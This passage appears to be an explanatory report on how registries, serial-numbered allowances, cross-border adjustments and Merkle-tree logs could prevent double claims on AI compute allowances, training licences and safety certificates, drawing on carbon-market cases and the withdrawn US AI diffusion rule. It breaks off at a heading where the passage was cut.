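# Preventing double claims on compute allocations, training licences and safety certificates among AI developers

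## What counts as claiming the same compute, licence or certificate twice

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised processors, called AI chips, which they install by the thousand in data centres. "Compute" means the processing these chips supply. Many proposals for governing AI start with compute because large models need so much of it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, points out that compute is physical, so an authority can restrict it, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. Engineers can also measure compute.

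Governing AI through compute creates records. A regulator may want an inventory of who has which chips, or a set amount of compute that each company may use (an allocation). It may require permission for a particular training run (a training licence), or an auditor's signed statement that a model met a requirement (a safety certificate). These records lose their value if two parties or two models can rely on the same record when the rules allow only one to do so. Four invented cases show different forms this can take.

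- A regulator grants a developer an allowance of 10^26 operations, the single calculations by which engineers measure a training run. The developer uses all of it to train one model, then cites the same allowance for a second run of the same size at another data centre.
- A leasing company owns a rack of 72 chips. Two AI developers each list that rack as their own in the inventories they send to their regulators.
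- A data-centre operator runs the rack without a break for thirty days, which yields 72 × 24 × 30 = 51,840 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip available for one hour). The operator declares some of those hours twice, once for training a language model and once for a weather simulation.
- An auditor tests a model and signs a certificate that it passed. The developer retrains the model on new data and shows a customer the old certificate for the new model.

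### Double issuance, double use and double claim

Carbon markets have faced a similar problem for longer. A carbon credit records that somebody cut or removed a quantity of greenhouse gas, and its holder can count it towards a climate target. *Addressing the risk of double counting emission reductions under the UNFCCC* (Schneider, Kollmuss and Lazarus, 2015) distinguishes double issuance, in which two units are issued for the same reduction, from double claiming, in which the same reduction is counted in both a greenhouse-gas inventory and the tally of traded units. The Oeko-Institut's *What makes a high-quality carbon credit?* also defines double use, in which one credit is counted twice towards a target.

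The terms apply to AI with small changes. Double issuance means creating two valid records for one thing, as when two registries list the same rack under different developers. Double use means using one valid record more than once, as the developer with the 10^26 allowance did. A double claim is the broader offence, and the term covers more than "double claiming" does in the carbon market. It occurs when two parties rely on the same allocation, licence or certificate, or one party relies on it for two runs or models, and the rules allow only one.

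Double issuance does not always lead to a double claim. Two records for the same rack do no harm while one of them is unused. The Oeko-Institut makes the same point about credits, where double issuance leads to double counting only if more than one of the credits counts towards a target. A double claim can also occur without double issuance or double use. A developer who shows an old certificate for a retrained model has only one certificate, and showing it does not use it up. The fault is that the developer applies a certificate that is true of the earlier model to a model it does not describe.

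### False claims and harmless repetition

A developer that lists a rack it never bought, or reports a test that nobody ran, makes a plain false claim. A verifier (anyone who checks the claim, such as a regulator, an auditor, another state or a rival company) can in principle expose it by comparing that one claim with the facts. Double claims are harder to expose because each claim may pass the same check on its own. If the same rack is listed in two inventories, an inspector checking either one will find the rack with the right serial numbers. The error appears only when somebody compares the two inventories.

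Penalties for lying cover only part of the problem. California's frontier AI law provides for civil penalties of up to $1,000,000 per violation when a large developer makes materially false statements about its compliance (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Such a penalty might deter a company that knows its server rack also appears in someone else's inventory. It would do little about two companies that each believe the rack is theirs because of a badly drafted lease.

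In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish false declarations from honest ones that still break the rules, as when a developer openly declares a deployment and hopes that nobody notices the missing approval. Double claims can take either form. An operator who attributes the same compute hours to two jobs has made a false declaration. A developer who truthfully declares two runs but cites one allowance for both has not lied about the compute, so the verifier has to notice that the allowance was reused.

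Reporting the same training run or model more than once can be harmless or even useful. Under a reporting scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the compute would check that notification before granting access. The scheme is meant to have both parties vouch for the same run. A developer may also have to report one model to several authorities, which is harmless because a report uses nothing up. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explains that the laws of California, New York and Illinois all cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state.

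Harmless repetition can still mislead a verifier who adds the reports together. If a regulator sums what cloud providers and their customers declare, it will mistakenly count every rented chip-hour twice. Putting the same run identifier on both reports would prevent this.

Double claims are harder to identify when several parties hold rights to the same thing. The German Environment Agency warns in its factsheet *Funding climate-friendly soil management* (2022) that double counting is a particular risk where ownership, use and management of farmland lie in different hands, because it may not be clear who has the sole right to claim an emissions reduction. Chips can also involve several parties: a finance company that owns them, an operator that houses them, a cloud company that rents them out and a developer that runs jobs on them. Baker and colleagues propose that both owners and users of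 large clusters make declarations. An owner and a tenant can both truthfully list the same rack if one lists it as owned and the other as rented, but two tenants cannot both truthfully list the same chips for the same hours.

### Why chip-hours, licences and certificates behave differently

Two jobs can share a chip, but their shares of each chip-hour cannot add up to more than one hour. A verifier with complete declarations can therefore sometimes prove a double claim by adding them up. If two jobs each claim 30,000 chip-hours on the rack that supplied 51,840, at least one declaration is wrong. A total within the rack's supply is only weak evidence that no hours were claimed twice. If the operator had declared one 20,000-hour job twice, the total of 40,000 would still have been below 51,840.

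A training licence is text that can be copied perfectly, so nothing physical stops a company from using it for a second run. Its terms determine whether it covers a single run or any number of runs up to a given size, and a verifier has to know them before calling a second run a violation. The terms also have to settle unclear cases, such as whether a run that crashes and restarts from a saved copy is still the same run.

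A developer can show the same safety certificate to a regulator, an insurer and any number of customers, because showing it does not use it up. However, the certificate applies only to the model or developer that the auditor examined.

In late 2026 these instruments are at different stages. Allocations exist, both in ordinary cloud contracts and in US export control. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent, though none had shipped by then. Compute allowances, which an authority would issue under a cap and the holder would give up on use, are still proposals, as are training licences in the United States. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting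 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary testing framework and adds that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing new models. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. One compute licence does exist, under a rule of November 2026. Suppliers need it to export advanced chips that they know will give Chinese and certain other foreign entities remote access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The licence covers the supply of hardware, and nobody needs one merely to start a large training run. Safety certificates are further along than training licences but less established than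 allocations. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, while California's law, in force since January 2026, relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

### Who gains from which error

A cap on compute gives developers a reason to make an allowance cover more work than it should. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job with its chip-hours, publish the totals by category and shift compute away from "capabilities R&D", the research and training that make models more capable. Their example company spends 64% of its compute on that category, and their announcement estimates the effect of a 15% cap. The company would have to move about half of its compute to other work. If the cap took the form of allowances, it could move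 less by charging two experiments to one allowance. Dean and Larsen expect this sort of pressure. They list deception by executives, conspiracies unknown to the leadership, and a drift in which staff come to favour whatever makes the reported number look good, without anyone setting out to deceive.

A data-centre operator with something to hide has the opposite interest. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the auditor's job into checking that the visible compute follows the claimed allocation and checking that no other compute is being used out of view. Suppose 10,000 of the rack's 51,840 hours went to a forbidden training run. The operator's honest declarations cover only 41,840 hours, and an auditor will ask about the gap. The operator can either say the chips were idle or over-declare permitted work. A real job reported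 twice is probably the best filler, because the second entry comes with genuine code, data and results. A verifier who looks only for totals that are too large will miss this, because the declared hours add up to the rack's capacity.

Sellers and borrowers gain by making capacity look larger than it is. Dechert, in *New AI Export Controls* (2026), warns lenders to data centres that licensing constraints can affect project delivery, customer revenue and collateral value, and therefore debt service and refinancing. A borrower whose loan depends on these has a motive to pledge the same rack to two lenders, and a cloud company short of chips has a motive to promise the same hours to two customers. These motives are an inference from how the financing works. Dechert is writing about export rules and does not allege that anyone has pledged chips twice.

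### Two conditions, and the tools that serve them

Two conditions would together rule out all of these errors. The record condition is that each record has at most one holder, who can spend it at most once. The matching condition is that each record matches exactly one real chip, chip-hour, run or model. It also requires that no two valid records of the same kind stand for the same chip or chip-hour. Certificates need no such rule, since two auditors may each certify the same model.

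Registering each item only once and allowing each registration to be claimed only once are separate conditions, and either can hold while the other fails. A registry might track every transfer perfectly but list one rack under two serial numbers, or every chip might be uniquely identified while developers pass around copies of a single allowance. Carbon programmes have had to meet both conditions, which the GHG Protocol's *Land Sector and Removals Standard and Guidance* (2026) combines in one requirement for credits, "unique issuance and claiming". The Carbon Offset Guide, a reference site on credits, explains that programmes prevent double use mainly with registries that give each credit a serial number and track its owner. To prevent double issuance, they check that project boundaries do not overlap and watch for projects registered with another programme.

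For AI, registries and logs help meet the record condition. The matching condition depends on chip identity, on compute accounting (comparing all declared uses of a set of chips with what those chips could have done) and on binding, which makes a record valid for one particular chip, run, model or party. Strength in one condition does not make up for weakness in the other. Baker and colleagues reason that a rational violator will try to evade the check least likely to catch it, so a verification system is roughly as good as its weakest part.

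Most of the proposed mechanisms combine a few standard tools, one of which is the hash, a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a well-designed formula, nobody can feasibly find two files that share a hash. A developer can therefore commit to one exact version of a model by handing over its hash while keeping the model private. However, a trivially altered copy gets a new hash, so different hashes do not prove that two models differ in any way that matters.

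A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one that the signer keeps secret and one that the signer publishes. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact text. Signatures stop forgery but not double use, because a copy of a signed licence is as valid as the original.

An attestation is a signed statement about a fact, made by a device, an auditor or an authority. Baker and colleagues describe AI chips whose own software signs messages with a secret key that the owner cannot read or overwrite without leaving evidence. A signed message confirming that the chip did certain work during a certain period serves as a receipt. An attestation is only as reliable as its signer, and the same researchers see reasons to think attackers could break the security features in current chips.

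A registry is a database in which a responsible operator records who holds what. When a developer spends an allowance, the operator marks it as spent and refuses any later attempt to spend it. Everyone else has to trust the operator not to make mistakes or secretly alter an entry.

An append-only log reduces that need for trust. The operator can add entries but cannot change past ones without detection, usually because each new entry includes a hash that depends on all the earlier ones. Altering an old entry changes every later hash, so anyone who kept a copy of a later hash can detect the change. The log does not prevent false or duplicate entries, so somebody still has to check it for them.

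## Central registries of compute allowances and licences

A central registry is the most direct way to stop two parties from claiming the same allowance or licence. An allowance belongs to whoever the registry lists as its holder, so a developer gains nothing by copying the letter that announced it. Because no government issues compute allowances yet, the evidence on how such a registry would work comes from two proposals, from a US export rule that the government dropped before companies had to comply, and from carbon markets, where registries track valuable assets and have dealt with fraud.

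### One allowance from issue to cancellation

Suppose an authority caps training compute and issues allowances in units of 10^23 operations. Developer A may use 10^26 operations, so it receives 1,000 units. The registry operator gives every unit its own serial number and makes five entries over the units' lifetime.

| Entry | Event | Units | Holder afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The authority issues the units | 1–1,000 | The authority |
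| 2 | The authority credits them to developer A | 1–1,000 | Developer A |
| 3 | A sells some of them to developer B | 601–1,000 | Developer B |
| 4 | A surrenders the rest for training run 17 | 1–600 | The authority |
| 5 | The authority cancels the surrendered units | 1–600 | Nobody |

When units are issued, the operator checks that their serial numbers are new and that the total stays under the cap. At entry 3, it checks that A holds units 601 to 1,000 and that the instruction came from A. At entry 4, A declares that run 17 used 6 × 10^25 operations and surrenders the 600 units that cover it. The operator records the run's identifier next to those serial numbers, so an inspector can trace a run to its units or a unit to the only run it covered.

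Surrendering a unit moves it to the authority's account, where it still exists. Cancelling a unit destroys it, so nobody can hold it again. In 2010, used carbon credits returned to the market because they had been surrendered but not cancelled.

The operator can check its records at any time by confirming that every unit issued is either in exactly one account or on the cancelled list. After entry 5, B holds 400 units and the authority has cancelled 600, for a total of 1,000. Any other total means somebody has made a mistake or tampered with the list.

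Serial numbers guard against a common accident in which a registry carries out the same transfer twice. Suppose A transfers 400 units to B, but the confirmation gets lost and A's software sends the instruction again. A registry that keeps only balances, as a bank does, might move another 400 units, but one that tracks serial numbers rejects the second instruction because A no longer holds units 601 to 1,000.

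Training licences go through fewer stages than compute allowances. If a licence covers one run, the developer names the run, the registry operator marks the licence as used, and any later attempt to use it for another run fails the check. If a licence covers any number of runs up to a given size each, the developer never surrenders it, so the operator can only confirm who holds it, how large a run it permits and when it expires.

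### Two transfers that arrive together

Suppose that, before entry 3, A sends two instructions for units 601 to 1,000, one transferring them to B and the other to developer C. A may be cheating, or two of its employees may each have made a sale. The registry runs on two servers, and each receives one of the instructions at the same time. Each server confirms that A holds the units and approves the transfer. One then credits B and the other credits C. The 400 units now appear in two accounts, so the registry shows 1,400 units although only 1,000 were issued.

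Each server's check was correct when made, but in the short gap between checking and writing, the other server could act on the same outdated information. The operator closes this gap by putting all instructions into one queue and finishing each before starting the next. If B's transfer comes first, B gets the units, and C's transfer then fails because A no longer holds them.

The registry can prevent double use with either B or C first, provided that every server and backup copy follows the same order. If the main database put B first and the backup put C first, switching to the backup after a power failure would change the owner of 400 units. Surrenders have to join the same queue, or A could sell units 1 to 600 at the moment it surrendered them for run 17.

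Whether the holder deserved the units is a separate question. If C had paid a week before B, a court could order the operator to move the units from B to C. The operator would do this by adding a new entry, and the units would still have had only one holder at any time.

### Proposals for tradable compute permits

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which the World Economic Forum published in February 2026, proposes a cap on the compute available for high-stakes training runs. A regulator would decide which runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signals of capability. Developers would obtain permits denominated in units of compute, partly through auctions, and could trade them. The number of permits that a run needs would depend on a risk multiplier, which independent evaluators would inform. Christoph gives the rule only in words,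 but it amounts to:

permits required = compute used × risk multiplier

He suggests no values for the multiplier. If a developer with strong safeguards had a multiplier of 0.8, for example, it would need permits for 8 × 10^25 operations to do a run of 10^26. A developer with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 would need permits for 1.5 × 10^26.

The multiplier would make a registry harder to check. In the example above, which has no multiplier, 600 surrendered units always mean 6 × 10^25 operations, and a verifier can compare that with the number the chips performed. With multipliers, 600 units could cover a larger or smaller run, so the operator would have to record the multiplier that applied at surrender. The cap would also become less exact. If every developer had a multiplier of 0.8, permits for 100 units of compute would cover 125.

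Christoph would enforce permits through random audits and escalating penalties, but does not describe a registry, serial numbers or a way to retire a used permit. Without a registry, random audits are a weak defence against double use. Suppose a developer uses one permit for two runs and an auditor has an independent 10% chance of examining each. The auditor would see both runs, and so could notice the repeated permit, in only 1% of cases. With a registry, examining one of the runs would usually be enough, because the registry operator would have marked the permit as used for the other.

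Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, aim at a different problem. They want to make AI more energy-efficient, and they would cap only inference, the running of finished models for users, because they think a cap on training would harm research. Each company above a size threshold would receive free allowances every year according to the formula

A = O × B × C

Here O is the number of operations the company performs, B is a benchmark for the power each operation should take, and C is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the authority can raise or lower for a particular company. A company whose hardware takes E per operation can perform F = A / E operations.

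Bornstein and Bedi express B and E in watts per operation, but an operation uses energy, so this example uses joules. Suppose a company performs 10^27 operations, the benchmark is 10^-12 joules per operation and C is 1. The company receives an allowance of 10^15 joules, about 278 gigawatt-hours. If its hardware needs only 0.8 × 10^-12 joules per operation, it can either perform 25% more operations or keep its workload constant and sell a fifth of its allowance.

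The formula makes double claims possible before any trading starts. Since O comes from the company's own level of activity, a company that reported the same operations at two data centres would receive more allowances.

Bornstein and Bedi also model how companies would respond. They assume that the harm from using too little compute falls as 1/x^k when a company performs x operations, and that each operation costs a. With no cap, the company's best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If allowances trade at a price b per operation, the best choice is x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). This is always smaller, because each operation now also uses up an allowance the company could have sold. With k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, the company cuts its use from 1 unit to 0.5. If its allowance is 0.8 units, it sells the remaining 0.3.

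This result depends on the model's assumption that the operations a company performs and the operations it sells together stay within F. A company that could exceed this limit undetected would sell its whole allowance of 0.8 and still perform 1 unit of operations, which, with the same numbers, would raise its payoff from −1.6 to 0.4. Bornstein and Bedi say that the authority should penalise overuse harshly, but their procedure covers only the benchmark, the assistance factors, distribution, trading and saving allowances for later years. It has no step at which companies surrender allowances for what they used, and no registry for detecting when a company uses an allowance it has sold.

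### Country allocations in the US diffusion rule

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 is the closest any government has come to rationing compute. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, wrote it to limit how many advanced chips could go to most of the world. Close allies faced few limits, and a restricted group that includes China faced a presumption of refusal. Each country in between had an allocation for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described this as about 50,000 advanced chips per country, or about 15,800 TPP per chip. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its country's allocation.

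BIS planned to keep the count itself. The text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, required BIS to add up the TPP of the chips it had licensed for each destination since the start of 2025. BIS would normally approve applications until a country reached its limit and refuse them after that. Applicants had to attach a purchase order for the chips, which made it harder to reserve part of a country's allocation with a speculative request. BIS also promised to publish each country's running total.

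Under this scheme, each country had a counter, and no one would have held or traded units. BIS controlled both the counter and the licences that moved it, so two licences could not draw on the same part of the allocation as long as BIS kept accurate records. The limit applied to chips installed in the country, which were harder to track because BIS said that chips would stop counting if they were lost, damaged, relocated or resold. If an owner moved 5,000 chips from one country to another, BIS would have had to subtract 79,000,000 TPP from the first country's counter and add the same amount to the second's. The chips would have counted twice if BIS recorded only the arrival, and not at all if it recorded only the departure.

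The rule also gave approved data-centre companies separate allocations. A company with "national validated end user" status could install 633,000,000 TPP in a country by early 2025, rising to 5,064,000,000 in 2027, and these chips did not count towards the country's own limit. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the example of a company, ABC, whose chips count against the host country's limit while it buys them under ordinary licences. Once ABC gains the special status, it has its own allocation. The document does not make clear whether the chips ABC already owned would then leave the country's total. Because both limits covered installed chips, the older ones might have counted under both.

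Small orders were more exposed to double use. Any eligible buyer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year from all sellers combined, roughly 1,700 of the same chips, without a licence. Before shipping, each seller had to obtain a certificate from the buyer stating that the order would not take the buyer over the limit. The seller then had up to 30 days after export to send the certificate to BIS.

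Suppose a buyer ordered 1,000 chips from each of two sellers on the same day. Each order came to 15,800,000 TPP, which was within the limit, but the combined 31,600,000 TPP exceeded it. Neither seller could see the other's order, and both could ship before BIS had either certificate. This is the same problem as the two simultaneous transfers, but with no queue to put the orders in sequence. BIS could have found the excess by adding up the certificates, but by then the chips would already have been abroad.

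The counting method never had a real test. BIS announced the rule's withdrawal two days before companies had to start complying on 15 May 2025, arguing that the rule would have stifled American innovation (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The announcement did not remove the rule's text, and the eCFR still carried the country allocations in June 2026. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinded them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

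The same rule created the remote-access licence described earlier, which uses a threshold instead of a quota. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 TPP. BIS adds together "linked" data centres that share workloads, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one cluster between two buildings.

### Used credits that returned to the market

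Carbon markets have operated registries at scale, and their experience shows that serial numbers prevent only some kinds of double counting. A registry can block a second attempt to spend the same credit (double use). It cannot detect double issuance on its own, because when two programmes issue credits for the same forest, both credits look valid. It also cannot resolve double claiming, where the countries selling and buying a credit both count the reduction towards their climate pledges. Each country's accounts can look correct, and the two have to agree which of them will give up the claim.

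Double use of carbon credits became a public scandal in March 2010. Factories in the EU's emissions trading system had to surrender one unit for each tonne they emitted. They could use EU allowances or, within limits, "certified emission reductions", credits from UN-approved projects in poorer countries. Hungarian companies surrendered such credits to their government, which sold them instead of cancelling them. According to Reuters' *Hungary sells used CO2 permits sparks EU regard* (2010), Hungary's environment ministry confirmed that it had agreed to sell 2 million used credits to a trading firm, which would probably resell them in Japan.

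The ministry defended Hungary's resale of used credits by saying that it had withdrawn one national emission unit for each credit it sold. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty then in force, had given each richer country a stock of these units, and Hungary had far more than it needed. If a Hungarian factory emitted one tonne and the buyer of its old credit emitted another, one national unit and one credit still covered the two tonnes. Climate Action Network's *Banking of AAU Surpluses Considered Harmful* (2010) accepted that the practice was not in itself illegal, and explained that the credits sold for slightly more than national units would have. It also warned that the practice could seriously undermine the EU carbon price if countries did it on a large scale.

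Some credits that EU factories had already surrendered came back to Europe, where they could cover a second EU factory's emissions, although EU rules prohibited this reuse. I4CE's *Closing the door to fraud in the EU ETS* dates the discovery to 16 March 2010 and describes the number still circulating as relatively small. Even so, the BlueNext exchange stopped trading in this type of credit the next day and reopened on 22 March after blocking the used ones.

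REKK's *The recycled CER cabaret* reports that Hungary sold the credits on condition that they not return to the EU. *CO2 Market Rift Over Hungary May Shrink Trading, Investors Say* (2010) reports that the Hungarian broker said it had resold them on the same condition. It also reports that the London trader who bought them said it had told its Hong Kong client that companies had already surrendered them once. The condition bound each buyer only through its contract with the previous seller. Nothing in the registry prevented a later owner from selling the credits to an EU factory.

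Chestney (2010) reported on 18 March that, as a remedy, the European Commission would block used credits from re-entering the EU system starting in August. Until then, it would stop companies from counting credits against their emissions, except during a two-week period before a deadline.

An AI regulator could also be tempted to resell surrendered allowances. If it had spare national capacity, it could sell them to a developer abroad and the country's totals might still balance. But the sale would break a rule that each allowance supports only one training run. The registry operator can prevent this by cancelling allowances the moment developers surrender them. If the law allows resale for some purposes, the registry entry for each unit should record the restriction, so that every later purchase has to comply with it.

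### When two countries keep separate registries

If each country runs its own registry, an allowance transferred abroad has to be removed from one registry and added to another. Suppose country X transfers 100 units to country Y. If Y's registry credits the units before X's removes them, both registries hold them for a time, and a developer in each country could use them. If X's registry removes them first and the message to Y gets lost, the units vanish. Linked registries usually avoid both outcomes by having X's registry freeze the units, Y's registry credit them, and X's registry delete them when the confirmation arrives. If the confirmation never comes, the units stay frozen in X until staff resolve the problem, which may delay a training run but prevents the units from being used twice.

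Freezing protects against accidents, but a dishonest country could keep units after telling its partner it had deleted them. The Kyoto system therefore placed a central UN transaction log between the national registries, and the log's administrator assessed the registries. *Standard Independent Assessment Report* (Nagata, 2010) assessed Hungary's registry in August 2010. A central log can detect a country's attempt to transfer the same serial number twice, but it could not have stopped Hungary's resale by itself, because each of those transfers moved a valid unit from its recorded holder.

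A registry shared by several countries can order transfers between countries in the same way as transfers between companies, because all the accounts sit in one database. The EU set up its Union Registry by a regulation of October 2010, which the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* lists among its documents. However, the members must trust one operator and give it their companies' records. EU states already shared a court and a body of law when they agreed to this. States competing in AI might refuse to let a rival run the registry, and might also refuse to show a neutral operator how much compute their laboratories hold.

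The third arrangement keeps both lists and makes one side deduct what the other adds. This is the "corresponding adjustment" under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, the part of the treaty that lets countries trade emission cuts. Climate Focus' *Article 6 Corresponding Adjustments* explains that the selling country must "un-count" a reduction that the buying country will count towards its own pledge.

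Suppose country X would have emitted 100 million tonnes, but a project cuts this to 90. X sells the reduction of 10 to country Y, which emits 100. Without an adjustment, X reports 90 and Y also reports 90 after subtracting its purchase. Their reports add up to 180, although the two countries emitted 190. With an adjustment, X adds the 10 back and reports 100, so the total is correct. X could instead lower its target by 10, which would have the same effect on whether it met its pledge.

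Two countries with compute caps could do the same. If countries X and Y each had a cap of 1,000 units and X sold 200 to Y, X's cap would fall to 800 and Y's would rise to 1,200, keeping the total at 2,000. Each country would publish its deductions and additions so that anyone could check that they cancelled out, but neither would have to reveal which companies were involved.

The method depends on both countries counting over the same period. UNFCCC (2021), the UN climate body, asked its technical advisers to work on adjustments between countries with single-year pledges and countries with multi-year pledges. If a country's pledge covers only 2030 but it sells 10 units each year from 2026 to 2030, a deduction for 2030 alone removes 10 units, while its buyers may have counted 50. The US diffusion rule's allocations covered three years, so a partner country with annual limits would have needed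 a rule for converting between the two.

Adjustments are also less useful for AI because countries make them when they report, perhaps a year or more after the transfer. A country that finds it has double-claimed emission cuts can buy more later, but a developer that finds it has trained a model on an allowance somebody else had used cannot return the compute, and the model will still exist. Where a cap is meant to prevent a particular large run, linked registries or a shared list offer more protection, because they can block the transfer before the run begins.

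Adjustments also depend on each country issuing allowances for different things. A data centre in one country that belongs to a company in another could receive allowances from both, and later adjustments would not reveal this if nobody reported a transfer. The two governments would have to decide whether location or ownership determines which of them issues the allowances. BIS used both in the diffusion rule, counting ordinary chips by destination and the chips of approved companies by owner.

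### What the operator can do, and what others must trust

The main strength of a central registry is that it stops double use when somebody attempts it, while random audits, national reports and buyers' certificates can only reveal it later. Mistakes are also simple to fix. If a clerk credits 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the operator can add an entry deducting the extra 9,000 and keep the original on file. The technical demands of a registry for a few dozen developers making a small number of large training runs are modest compared with those of a bank.

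A central registry's users have to trust its operator. A dishonest operator could credit a favoured company with units that do not exist, or erase a surrender so that the company could use its units again. An append-only log would make the erasure detectable. In the Hungarian case the government was the seller, so a watchdog it appointed might have had little reason to intervene. A separate body that publishes the total issued, the total cancelled and the serial numbers of cancelled units would at least let other countries check the totals.

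A thief can steal allowances from a registry with only a user's credentials. Early in 2010, internet fraudsters tricked factories into giving up their passwords and stole carbon allowances, according to *CO2 Market Rift Over Hungary May Shrink Trading, Investors Say*. The registry would have recorded such transfers as valid, since they appeared to come from the account holder. An operator can reverse a theft of compute allowances if the thief still holds them. If an innocent developer has bought them and used them for training, the operator needs a rule for who bears the loss. Requiring two employees to approve a transfer, and holding it for several days before it takes effect, would prevent many thefts. The delay should cause little disruption, since developers plan large runs well in advance.

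Trading creates a risk of tax fraud that an accurate registry does not address. I4CE describes how carbon traders exploited value-added tax, a sales tax that the seller reports to the government. It notes that this fraud can occur in any market where valuable goods change hands quickly and the seller reports the tax. Tradable compute permits would meet both conditions in countries with such a tax. A registry for allowances that nobody may sell avoids this risk, but companies lose the flexibility that Christoph and Bornstein and Bedi both want from a market.

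A compute registry would also hold information that competitors and foreign intelligence services would want. Large purchases of allowances could reveal that a developer was preparing a new model, and surrenders could reveal the size of the training run. Carbon registries hold commercial data too, but a steelworks' emissions seldom reveal its next product. Publishing every holding would help rivals catch double claims but would also expose developers' plans. Cryptographic methods for comparing secret registries are meant to detect double claims without that exposure.

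Political discretion may be the most serious objection, because the operator can follow every rule and the result may still be unfair. The diffusion rule divided countries into tiers, and those in the lower tiers objected. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes the European Commission's complaint that the rule would have reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The SIA (2025), the US semiconductor industry's association, told BIS that the rule rested on inaccurate data and imposed a quota system on many mainstream computing products. A new administration then ended the allocations within months, so countries could not have relied on them when planning data centres. A replacement draft in early 2026 would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world and made approvals depend partly on agreements between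 governments, according to *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* (Eastland, 2026). The Commerce Department withdrew that draft as well.

A formula reduces this discretion but does not remove it. Under Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, the authority would choose the benchmark and could change the assistance factor for a single company, for example as a penalty for monopolistic behaviour. Christoph's auctions would allocate permits by price, but the regulator would still set the cap and define high-stakes runs. A small change in a developer's risk multiplier could also be worth a lot of money. A developer that suspected favouritism would need to see the factors applied to its rivals, which would reveal something about those rivals' safeguards or hardware.

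## Public append-only logs

An append-only log keeps a registry operator from secretly erasing a surrender. The operator still writes every entry, but publishes enough data for outsiders to check that an entry is there and that nobody has changed an earlier one. The checks take little computation because the operator arranges the entries in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree.

### Eight claims in a hash tree

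Suppose a public log of compute allowances holds eight claims, and claim 3 is developer A's surrender of units 1 to 600 for training run 17. The operator hashes each claim separately, which gives h1 to h8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 together. It repeats this with the results until one hash is left.

```
                   h12345678
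             /                   \
         h1234                   h5678
        /     \                 /     \
     h12       h34           h56       h78
    /   \     /   \         /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4       h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The hash at the top is the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and publishes both. Changing one digit of claim 3 would change h3, h34, h1234 and the root.

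*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's specification for public logs of website certificates, also has the operator put a 0 byte in front of each claim before hashing it, and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes. Without these bytes, somebody could join h3 and h4 and present the result as a claim, because it would hash to h34, which is in the tree.

Suppose cloud provider X wants to confirm that claim 3 is in the log before it lets A start run 17. A gives X the text of the claim, and the operator supplies three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. X then does four calculations.

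1. It hashes claim 3 to get h3.
2. It hashes h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. It hashes h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. It hashes h1234 with h5678 to get the root.

If the result equals the root that the operator signed, claim 3 is in the log. This is an inclusion proof, and X does not need to see the other seven claims to check it. To fake one, the operator would have to find other inputs that lead to the same root, which is infeasible.

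Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A list of every entry's hash would take up about 33.5 million bytes. A log of a billion entries needs 30 hashes.

### Proving that the past has not changed

An inclusion proof applies to the log at one moment, so the operator could still remove claim 3 later. A consistency proof guards against this by showing that an older version of the log is the beginning of the newer one.

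Suppose X saved the signed root when the log held six claims, so that root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The operator has since added claims 7 and 8, and now supplies h1234, h56 and h78. X first hashes h1234 with h56 and checks that the result matches the root it saved. It then hashes h56 with h78 to get h5678, hashes h1234 with h5678, and checks that the result matches the new root. The same h1234 and h56 produced both roots, so the first six claims must be unchanged and in the same order.

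If the operator had deleted or edited claim 3 in the meantime, it would need one value for h1234 that fitted both the old root and the new one, which it could not find in practice. According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof for a log of n entries contains at most log2(n), rounded up, plus one hashes. For a million entries, that is at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

The check works only if somebody has kept the old root. If every cloud provider discarded its copies, the operator could rebuild the log and nobody could prove that it had changed.

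### Finding an earlier use

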